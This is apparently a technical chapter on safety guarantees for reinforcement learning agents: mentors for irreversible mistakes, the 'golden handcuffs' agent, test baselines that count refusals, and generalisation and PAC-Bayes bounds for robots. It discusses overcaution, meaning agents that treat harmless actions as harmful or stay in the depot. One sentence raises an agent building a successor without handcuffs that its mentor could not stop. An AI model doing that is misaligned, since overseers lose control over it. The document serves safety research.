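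Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still count harmless actions as harmful, and they have no bound on how much this hampers the agent. They suggest that a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy, could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### Irreversible mistakes and occasional help

A mentor is most valuable when a mistake is irreversible. Most learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. Their proofs assume that no action does permanent damage, or that somebody resets the agent after each episode. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* shows what goes wrong without these assumptions in a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without a mentor, the agent can only find out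 which is which by trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. *Regret* is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. For the agent to be useful, they require the number of queries to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent needs help in an ever smaller share of steps.

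To let the agent learn from earlier answers, they assume *local generalisation*: the mentor's action for a similar input is almost as good as the mentor's action for the present one. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ a constant, then

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This is not enough for an agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as $T$ grows for any algorithm that satisfies the limit on queries. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor certainly would. The result holds even if the inputs are i.i.d. numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

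For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into many equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. A query in one section gives no information about the others. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, and the wrong action becomes slightly worse towards the middle of a section, at the fastest rate that local generalisation permits. The assumption therefore limits how bad each mistake can be, but not how many mistakes there are.

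With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L=1$ and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query. The agent guesses wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average, so the agent survives with a probability of about 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of steps. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of about 60% or more.

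The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known *learnable* class. One version of this assumption requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension* and the inputs not to be too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no decisions. Another version lets an adversary choose the inputs but applies a stricter measure of the class's complexity.

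The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the policy class and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks for help when the current input is far from every earlier query where the mentor chose the action the agent now intends to take, which limits how bad each mistake can be. Together, these limits make regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero. Neither assumption can simply be dropped. Without local generalisation, a single wrong action could be fatal, and the agent cannot avoid every error even when the policy class is learnable.

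The proved rates are slow. If $n$ is the number of input dimensions, the upper bound on regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the upper bound on the share of queries as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Halving the bound on the share of queries takes 64 times as many steps for $n=1$ and about four trillion times as many for $n=10$. An actual agent may learn much faster than these bounds, but they don't give a buyer a guarantee about the first year of use.

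Regret also measures an agent's safety only relative to its mentor, so if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up a use if no such mentor exists.

In this model, the agent's only aim is to survive. Plaut reports a later theorem for Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and no resets, where the agent must also earn reward. Under similar assumptions, the average regret per step and the query rate both go to zero. The theorem still assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

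### An agent with both theorems

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove a capability theorem and a safety theorem for the same agent, both of which hold in any computable environment. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and maximises expected reward under the resulting mixture.

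They widen the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of the same in familiar situations. In an unprecedented situation, it can't rule out that the reward will drop to $-L$ and stay there. It therefore has much more to lose than to gain from trying something new, hence the name "golden handcuffs". If its expected value falls to $-1$ or lower, a mentor takes over. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of permanent punishment is enough to trigger this.

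The safety theorem applies to any event $E$ that a computer program can recognise from the history of actions and observations. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has. This is because the prior includes environments in which the reward drops to $-L$ as soon as $E$ happens. Their combined weight is at least roughly $2^{-K(E)}$, and data cannot reduce it until $E$ happens.

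To learn from its mentors, the agent also lets one of them act for a while at random times, and does this less often as time goes on. Under the capability theorem, the agent's expected future reward is close to or better than that of its best mentor in all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. This rules out an agent that does nothing, unless its mentors also do nothing.

The two theorems pull against each other through $L$. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the $L$ that safety requires. It also doubles the limit on how often a mentor has to step in for safety, which is

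$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w_\mu$ the prior weight of the true environment. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the environment takes 100 bits to describe, this comes to about 7,000 times $L$.

The random handovers are also frequent for a long time. With $\gamma=0.99$, the schedule in the theorem starts a handover about once every hundred free steps at step one million, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. Mentors would therefore be in control about 70% of the time at that point, and about 4% of the time by step one trillion.

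Nobody can build this agent as specified, because AIXI is incomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they report no experiments. The prior must contain the true environment, which is a mild condition when the prior contains every computable environment but a serious one for any practical substitute. Safety is again relative to the mentors, because the theorem does not rule out the agent repeating an event that a mentor has already caused.

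The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so the handcuffs keep it from good results that would take more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe a 2020 agent by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter as the closest predecessor. That agent was pessimistic about which model of the world is correct, instead of having an enlarged range of rewards, and used a more complicated rule for consulting its mentor. Its proof showed that it would eventually match a single mentor, but not how soon, and its safety bound was looser because it also depended on the complexity of the environment. The newer result is a clear advance in theory, but for someone judging a real robot it is mainly useful as an example of a complete claim, which limits both harm and lost performance and gives the trade-off between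 them.

### Plotting failures against return and refusals

Few practical methods have a theorem showing that they are useful, so their usefulness has to be measured. A fair test reports how often the policy failed, how much return it earned, and how often it refused or asked for help, all over the same episodes. Some training algorithms can return "no solution found" instead of a policy, and the test should also report the share of runs that end this way.

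These numbers mean little without baselines. The do-nothing policy shows how much safety and return are available for free. Testers should run it instead of assuming that it is harmless, since a car that stops on a motorway is not safe. A simple baseline, such as the unrestricted policy with help at random times, shows how much of the improvement comes from the method's judgement about *when* to ask. Here is an invented comparison for the delivery robot, with a porter who never hits anyone:

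| Policy | Completed alone | Handed to the porter | Contact with a person | Contacts per unaided delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the depot | 0% | 0% | 0% | none made |
| Always asks | 0% | 100% | 0% | none made |
| Unrestricted | 95% | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Unrestricted, asks at random half the time | 47% | 50% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Method A | 46% | 50% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Method B | 76% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

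Method A halves the number of contacts, but tossing a coin does almost the same. Method B asks less often and is far safer when it acts alone. Most methods have an adjustable threshold, so the best display is a curve for each method, with failures or return plotted against the share of episodes in which it asked. Plotting only one point per method can hide that another method does better at the same rate of asking.

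Plaut describes such a plot for CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then tested several methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared the results with a line for handing over at random.

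Two of the more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than that line. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent pursuing the wrong goal takes longer, so it has more chances to ask. The rule would be much less suitable where pursuing the wrong goal does immediate harm.

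A good result can be hard to interpret when a baseline is missing. In another experiment that Plaut describes, 12 large language models did 144 simulated tasks with software tools. With instructions on exactly when to quit a risky task, the models' average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is strong evidence that the added instructions barely reduce helpfulness. But as Plaut notes, the experiment didn't test instructions to simply be cautious, so the safety gain may not come from quitting.

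An unrestricted baseline shows how much reward is lost by using a safe method. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its comparison of methods that learn to predict cost. On one simulated driving task with a listed cost limit of 5, the unrestricted policy earned a reward of 7.5 at a cost of 10.3. Only one of the other four methods got below the limit, with a cost of 4.0 and a reward of 2.5. The paper's own method kept the full reward and cut the cost to 6.3, a better trade-off but still over the limit. Adding a parked car to the comparison would show how much of the 2.5 reward required any driving.

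Testers can use the same episodes to put a confidence bound on usefulness as well as safety, which lets them rule out a robot that is safe because it stays in the depot. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, they can apply the union bound, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for the bound on the failure rate and 2.5% for the bound on the refusal rate. For 1,000 independent deliveries, this increases Hoeffding's margin only from 3.9 to 4.3 percentage points.

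## What a generalisation bound for reinforcement learning would require

Fresh test deliveries can limit a robot's failure and refusal rates in the building where the testers ran them. A buyer with a different building needs a limit that covers new environments, and the maker would like to compute it from the training data, without holding back any buildings for testing. Researchers have studied such bounds for decades in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, a bound needs:

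- a defined population of environments, and independent samples from it
- a cost with a known maximum
- a way to handle data that depend on each other within an episode and change whenever the policy changes
- a limit on the complexity of the *policy class*, which is the set of policies that training could have produced
- use in environments from the same population as the sample

### Why supervised learning has it easier

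A program that classifies photographs gets one sample from each photograph, and a million photographs cost little, but a robot that must work in new buildings gets only one sample from each building. Somebody also has to define the population that the samples come from. In a simulator, the population is whatever the level generator produces, so experimenters can draw as many independent environments as they have computing time for. Robot makers test in office buildings whose owners agree to host a robot, rather than drawing buildings at random from a complete list, so the test buildings may be newer and emptier than most.

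A wrong label costs at most 1, but costs in reinforcement learning add up over an episode and may have no natural maximum. Suppose a robot knocks someone down a staircase in 1 delivery of 100,000, and the designers set the cost of this at 10 million. The expected cost is 100 per delivery, yet 1,000 test deliveries have a 99% chance of showing a cost of zero. Hoeffding's inequality still holds because its margin of error grows with the maximum cost, but here that margin is about 387,000. Scoring each episode as safe or unsafe avoids this problem but treats knocking someone downstairs the same as brushing against their sleeve. Many theorems instead rescale the total cost to lie between 0 and 1, so the error has to be converted back to the original units to be interpreted. If an episode can have 1,000 contact steps, an error of 0.05 means 50 steps.

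The steps within an episode are also not independent, because a robot's position at one step depends on the step before. A million steps from 1,000 deliveries are therefore not a million independent samples. The simplest remedy is to count each episode, or each building, as one sample. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect later states.

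A change of policy also changes the distribution of the data, because a robot that takes other corridors meets other people. A classifier's answers don't affect which photographs it receives next. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) shows how to remove this effect in a simulator. A simulator normally draws a random number each time something depends on chance, such as whether a person steps out of a doorway. Ng and Jordan instead draw all of an episode's random numbers in advance and call them, together with the starting state, a scenario. The outcome is then a fixed function of the policy and the scenario. The scenarios are i.i.d. and stay the same for every policy, as a set of photographs does for every classifier. This doesn't work in a real corridor, because nobody can replay events there with the same random numbers.

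Finally, data from offices cannot support a bound for hospitals unless somebody assumes a connection between the two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an explicit assumption of this kind. For every policy, the expected return in two tasks may differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between the tasks. On a new task $z$, the trained policy then falls short of the best possible return by at most

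$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+2L\min_i d(z_i,z),$$

where the $z_i$ are the training tasks and $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ limits the shortfall on them. The proof goes from the new task to the nearest training task and back, losing at most $Ld$ each way. A larger network can reduce only $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, while reducing the other term takes training tasks closer to the new one. The result does without a shared population, but somebody has to supply $L$ and $d$, and a glass door that the robot's sensors can't detect could make $L$ enormous.

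### The size of the policy class

In the union bound for a choice among $M$ policies, a network with a million 32-bit parameters makes $\ln M$ about 22 million. To keep the gap between the observed and the true failure rate below 0.05 at 95% confidence, the number of independent training environments must be at least

$$N=\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\times0.05^2}\approx\frac{22{,}000{,}000}{0.005}\approx4.4\text{ billion}.$$

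The confidence level hardly affects the bound, since $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 3. With fewer than about 11 million environments, the margin exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous.

This calculation treats every setting of the network as a separate policy, although many of them behave almost identically. The VC dimension instead measures how many different patterns of behaviour the class can produce. Ng and Jordan show that, for problems with two actions, the required number of scenarios grows polynomially with the VC dimension and does not depend on how complicated the environment is.

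With infinitely many actions, such as steering angles, even a very simple class of policies can be too complex. In Ng and Jordan's counterexample, each policy always takes one fixed action. Every action leads to a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy is worth 0. But the simulator uses a different rule for each action to turn its random number into an outcome. The rules vary so much that, for any finite set of scenarios, some action earns a reward of 1 in all of them. A search would pick that action and estimate its value as 1. To prevent this, they limit the complexity of the policies and the simulator together, and require that small changes in the state have limited effects.

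The *covering number* of a policy class is the smallest number of policies needed for every policy in the class to be close to at least one of them. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a number of training environments proportional to the logarithm of the covering number divided by $\varepsilon^2$ is enough to achieve an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best. With 1,000-step episodes and $\varepsilon=0.05$, two policies count as close only if their action probabilities differ by no more than about four parts in a million in every state.

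*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduced another measure, the *spanning capacity*, which concerns how hard it is to explore a single environment. It uses the coverage ratio between a policy's time in a situation and that situation's share of the data. The spanning capacity is the largest ratio for any policy in the worst possible environment for the policy class, given the data that cover the class best. Ten policies have a spanning capacity of at most ten, because an equal mix of their data covers all of them. A class that allows every sequence of 20 left-or-right choices has a spanning capacity of about a million.

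If a simulator can start from any state and action, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a sufficient number of samples, up to a constant factor, as

$$\frac{H\,C_{\text{span}}}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{M}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the episode length. A small spanning capacity is also necessary in this setting. It is not sufficient when the agent can only run whole episodes from the start.

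### Useful bounds for networks with billions of parameters

A huge network can still have a useful bound if a short description specifies what training changed. The union bound can divide the error probability $\delta$ unequally among policies. If a policy with a $C$-bit description gets a share of roughly $2^{-C}\delta$, the shares still add up to at most $\delta$, and $C\ln2$ plus some small terms replaces $\ln M$. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea.

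Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used compression to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended such bounds to a model with 70 billion parameters. Their bounds also allow for dependent data, because they use individual words and word fragments as data points instead of independent documents. Both results apply to predicting text, not to choosing actions.

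Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries whose answers could be checked automatically. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first, allowing very few numbers to change and rounding each of those to one of five levels.

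The compressed models kept 84–97% of the first models' accuracy. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds on their accuracy were 6 to 11 percentage points below their measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. A more ordinary method of fine-tuning the same model gave only vacuous bounds. The size of the margins suggests that the compressed models can be described in a few thousand bits. With a 5,000-bit description, a gap of 0.05 requires about 690,000 samples instead of 4.4 billion. The four datasets held between 440,000 and 2.5 million problems.

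So Zhu and colleagues mainly supply the limit on complexity. Scores of 0 or 1 bound the maximum cost, and drawing the random numbers in advance keeps the data from depending on the policy, much as in PEGASUS. The bounds still assume that the problems are i.i.d. draws from the population in which people will use the model, and Zhu and colleagues state that the bounds fail under distribution shift. The margin also depends on what counts as one sample. The 2.5 million database queries concern 16,583 databases. For a customer with a new database, the sample size is closer to 16,583, and the margin for a 5,000-bit description would be about 32 percentage points.

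### One failure in a million

A margin of several percentage points is acceptable for answers to mathematics problems, but not for a robot that must injure someone in at most one delivery in a million. Because Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, a margin of one in a million for one fixed policy with no failures at all takes

$$N=\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times(10^{-6})^2}\approx1.5\text{ trillion}$$

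deliveries. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as coin tosses, while the scores for a rare failure are almost always 0.

Bounds suited to rare events use this. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ independent deliveries without a failure is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives an upper limit on $p$ of $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, which shrinks as $1/N$. Three million deliveries without a failure are then enough.

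If training picked the policy from the million-parameter class, the formula must include $\ln M$ again, and the number of environments required rises to about 22 trillion, with no failure in any of them.

### Similar environments can still be intractable

A valid bound limits the gap between performance in training and in use, but training may still fail to find a policy that works in new environments. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that this can happen even when the environments are very similar and a single policy is best in all of them.

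Their condition of *Weak Proximity* requires all environments to share the same states and actions. Between any two environments, the reward for the same state and action may differ by at most $\xi_r$, and the total variation distance between the next-state distributions may be at most $\xi_{tr}$. There must also be one policy $\pi^*$ that comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return in every environment $M$ from the usual starting state $s_0$:

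$$V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*)\ge\max_\pi V_M^{s_0}(\pi)-\alpha.$$

*Strong Proximity* requires the same inequality from every state, not just from $s_0$.

If total reward is at most 1, the return of any policy differs between two such environments by at most $H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})$. This is the *simulation lemma*, which is related to the $He$ limit on model errors. When the differences are much smaller than $1/H$, a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. Malik and colleagues show that differences of only about $1/H$ can make the problem intractable under Weak Proximity. This holds even when the dynamics are identical, $\alpha$ is zero, each environment is easy to solve on its own, and the agent has a simulator that can start from any state.

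The environments in the proof all have the same layout, a maze in which the agent goes left or right at each of $H$ junctions. Halfway down, the maze has split into $2^{H/2-1}$ separate sections. In every environment, each section contains one path with a total reward of 1. This path differs between environments in every section except a single secret one, where it is always the same.

An agent can solve any one environment by picking a section, searching for the point where the rewards begin, and following them. But the path it finds will almost certainly be worth at most $2/H$ on average over all environments. Only the secret path is worth 1 everywhere. The first half of the maze contains no clue to it, because every section offers the same best return. The agent has to search section by section, and with $H=100$ there are about 560 trillion. (Malik and colleagues state a lower bound of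 order $2^H$ for two actions, whereas counting sections gives about $2^{H/2}$. Either number is exponential.)

The maze is contrived, and real buildings probably contain clues that it lacks. The theorem also counts only queries to the simulator, so sampling more training environments does not add to the total. Still, the theorem refutes the argument that a policy must generalise because the environments are similar and one policy suits them all. A generalisation bound for a policy trained in this maze could be valid and only confirm that the policy is poor.

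Strong Proximity rules the maze out, since no single policy could follow the moving paths in the other sections. For environments with identical, deterministic dynamics, Malik and colleagues then have an algorithm that works. At each step it tries every action in $n$ sampled environments, adds an estimate of the best return still available, and keeps the action with the highest average. With $|A|$ actions, it needs

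$$n=\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

environments per step to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, apart from terms for $\alpha$ and for errors in the estimate. This number is polynomial in $H$, so the problem counts as tractable. For 1,000 steps, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, it is 4.8 billion.

Finding a good policy can be intractable even in a single environment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study the search for the best policy in a class that may not contain the optimal one. They prove that no algorithm can do this efficiently in general, even if it can either return to any state it has already seen or start from a well-spread distribution of states. They give an algorithm that is efficient when it has both kinds of access and a few hidden states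 produce many different observations, as when a camera takes many different pictures of the same few corridors. A simulator can provide both kinds of access, but they are seldom both available in a real building.

### Not knowing which environment this is

A policy that is optimal in every training environment can still be the wrong choice for new environments from the same population. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must guess which of ten categories it belongs to. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times.

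Ghosh and colleagues used DQN, a standard algorithm, to train an agent to classify 10,000 pictures. The best policy for the training pictures is to give the right answer at once, so the agent never learned what to do after a mistake. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer until time ran out. Two variants performed just as well in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

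Suppose the training data make "shirt" 60% likely for some picture, "coat" 30% and "dress" 10%. An agent that keeps guessing "shirt" makes 8 mistakes on average, and one that tries the labels in order, most likely first, makes 0.5. An agent without memory doesn't know which labels it has already tried, so its best policy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 60%, 30% and 10%. It then makes about 1.7 mistakes on average.

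Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent doesn't see the full state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. The training data $D$ leave a posterior distribution over the environments that might be the true one. Each episode draws an environment $M$ from this distribution and keeps it fixed, and the agent observes everything except which one it is. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in use is

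$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The agent in the guessing game sees the whole picture, but it is unsure which rule connects pictures to categories.

This uncertainty can make a policy that is nearly always optimal worse than acting at random. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' constructions, an action earns 1 per step in most of the possible environments and loses $c$ in the others. If the others have a probability of 1% and $c$ is 200, always taking the action loses about 1 per step on average. Tossing a coin between this action and a harmless one loses half as much. Another construction has two equally likely environments and two risky actions, each of which earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other. The best policy without memory takes neither action, although doing nothing is not optimal in either environment. Similarly, a delivery robot at an unfamiliar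 door may do best to slow down or ask for help, which training in familiar buildings would never reward.

The guessing game also shows a weakness of bounds that depend only on training performance and the size of the policy class. If the class contains the DQN policy and both variants, all three get the same guarantee, even though they perform differently on new pictures.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm that trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. They tested it on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it earned higher returns than a standard algorithm in three games and about the same in the fourth. The results are encouraging for average return, but they include no bound and no separate measure of cost.

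No algorithm can completely remove the uncertainty before the agent enters the new environment. Ye and colleagues construct environments with opposite best actions, where any policy fixed in advance falls short of each environment's optimum by at least half the maximum reward on average. Unless such cases are excluded, a bound can only guarantee performance close to that of the best single policy for the whole population of environments.

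*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for policies trained on data that another policy collected. With recordings from $n$ independently sampled environments, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N/n}$ plus a term for how poorly the recordings cover what the best policy would do. Here $\mathcal N$ is the covering number. More recordings from the same environments reduce only the coverage term. The bound in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), for policies that imitate an expert, similarly has one term for the number of tasks and another for the number of demonstrations per task.

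Wang and colleagues' algorithms require each recording to be labelled with the environment it came from. Without these labels, the pooled data look like data from a single average environment, and the best policy for that environment can do poorly in all the real ones. In an example with two environments and three actions, the pooled data show a reward of 1 for two of the actions and 0 for the third. Yet a policy that takes only those two actions earns 0 on average across the two environments, while one that always takes the third earns 0.5.

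## Computing a bound during training with PAC-Bayes

Counting every policy that a large network could represent gives a vacuous bound, even if training explores only a small fraction of them. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far training moves the distribution over policies from where it started. Majumdar and colleagues use the same data and such a bound to train a robot and to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate in new environments.

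The bound comes from translating the problem into supervised learning. An environment takes the place of a photograph, the episode a policy produces there takes the place of the classifier's answer, and the episode's cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, takes the place of the error. Any bound for classifiers then applies to policies. The environment has to include everything that affects the episode, such as the starting position. The same bound applies if there is also randomness that a simulator can sample, such as gusts of wind, because training doesn't change the wind's distribution.

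### The procedure

1. Choose a *prior* $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments.
2. Draw $N$ environments independently from the population.
3. Find the *posterior* $P$, another distribution over policies, that minimises the training cost plus a complexity term.
4. Compute the final bound for this $P$ with a tighter formula.

The result is a randomised policy: for each new environment, the robot draws a policy from $P$. Let $C_S(P)$ be its average cost in the $N$ training environments and $C_D(P)$ its average cost in the whole population. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

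$$C_D(P)\le C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Step 3 minimises the right-hand side. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$ is the average of $\ln(P(\pi)/P_0(\pi))$ over policies $\pi$ drawn from $P$. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged, and it grows as $P$ concentrates on policies that the prior gave little weight. Despite their names, neither distribution has to express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any prior, though a bad one makes it loose.

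The proof explains why the prior has to come first. It measures the distance between two failure rates with

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For any one policy with training cost $p$ and true cost $q$, the average of $e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)}$ over random draws of the environments is at most $2\sqrt N$. Because the prior doesn't depend on the environments, this limit also holds when we average over all the policies in the prior. By Markov's inequality, the average over policies then exceeds $2\sqrt N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Finally, a general inequality for changing from one distribution to another converts this into a statement about every posterior at once, at a price of $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$:

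$$\mathrm{kl}\big(C_S(P)\,\|\,C_D(P)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

The designers can therefore choose $P$ however they like after seeing the data. Step 4 takes the largest value of $C_D(P)$ that satisfies this inequality, which is called inverting the KL divergence.

### Fifty policies by hand

Suppose a maker has 50 steering rules and gives each a prior weight of 1/50. After running all of them in 1,000 simulated buildings, the maker puts the whole posterior weight on one rule, which failed in 8.5% of the buildings. The KL divergence is $\ln 50$, or 3.91. With $\delta=0.01$, the other logarithm is 8.75, and the two add up to 12.66. The square-root formula gives

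$$0.085+\sqrt{12.66/2000}=0.085+0.080=0.165.$$

To invert the KL divergence, we look for the largest $q$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.085\|q)\le12.66/1000$, which is about 0.136.

Both numbers come from the same theorem. The square-root formula follows from the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\ge2(p-q)^2$, which, like Hoeffding's inequality, is very loose when failures are rare. If the chosen rule had never failed in training, the square-root formula would still give 0.080, but the KL inverse would give 0.013. Majumdar and colleagues train with the square-root formula because it is easier to minimise, but report the KL inverse.

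For only 50 policies, a union bound with the same kind of inversion works better than PAC-Bayes, giving 0.126. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PAC-Bayes is most valuable when the policy class is large but the good policies lie close together. A posterior can then cover the whole cluster, which requires a smaller KL divergence than picking out a single policy.

The complexity term is hard to keep small for neural networks. The usual prior is a normal distribution around some initial weights. If training shifts each of a million weights by one prior standard deviation, the KL divergence is 500,000. With 1,000 environments and $\delta=0.01$, keeping the square-root margin below 0.1 requires a divergence of at most about 11, so the typical weight can move by only 0.005 prior standard deviations. A PAC-Bayes bound for a large network therefore needs a prior that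 is already close to a good policy, or a way to train only a small part of the network.

### Results for a ground robot, a robot arm and a drone

In the main experiment, a simulated robot drove for five seconds at a constant speed through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. It steered away from nearby obstacles using a rule with two adjustable numbers. Different settings of these numbers gave 50 policies, each with equal prior weight. The loss for an episode was 1 if the robot hit anything and 0 otherwise. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments.

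| Training environments | Bound at 99% confidence | True collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound held each time, and with 10,000 environments it was close to the true collision rate. The first row also shows why a maker shouldn't report training results alone. The bound of 17.8% implies that the collision rate in those 100 training environments was at most about 5%, which understated the true rate by over 40%.

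A more flexible policy can perform better but have a weaker guarantee. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the 50 rules with a steering rule with ten continuous parameters, the true collision rate after training in 100 environments fell to 7.5%, but the bound rose to 22.4%.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects, using 2,000 objects from a database. A network already trained on photographs processed the camera image, and only its last three layers were new. The bound guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6% on new objects, and the arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 test objects. Some of this gap is avoidable, because it comes from estimating the randomised network's average failure rate on the training objects. Nobody can calculate this rate exactly, so they estimated it from 1,000 random draws of the weights, and allowing for error in the estimate lowers the guaranteed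 success rate by about five percentage points. An identical network trained without the complexity term succeeded on 78.0% of the test objects, so in this case the term seems to have reduced overfitting as well as providing a guarantee.

The drone experiment tested whether a guarantee from simulation would carry over to hardware. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the bound guaranteed success in at least 88.6% of new ones. A real 75-gram drone then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials flying through obstacles in a netted area. That agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because two failures in 20 trials are also compatible with a failure rate of 28%. The drone also had no obstacle sensor. A computer used motion-tracking data to calculate what a sensor would have shown, so the trials didn't test the effect of real sensor errors.

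### Allowing for a limited shift

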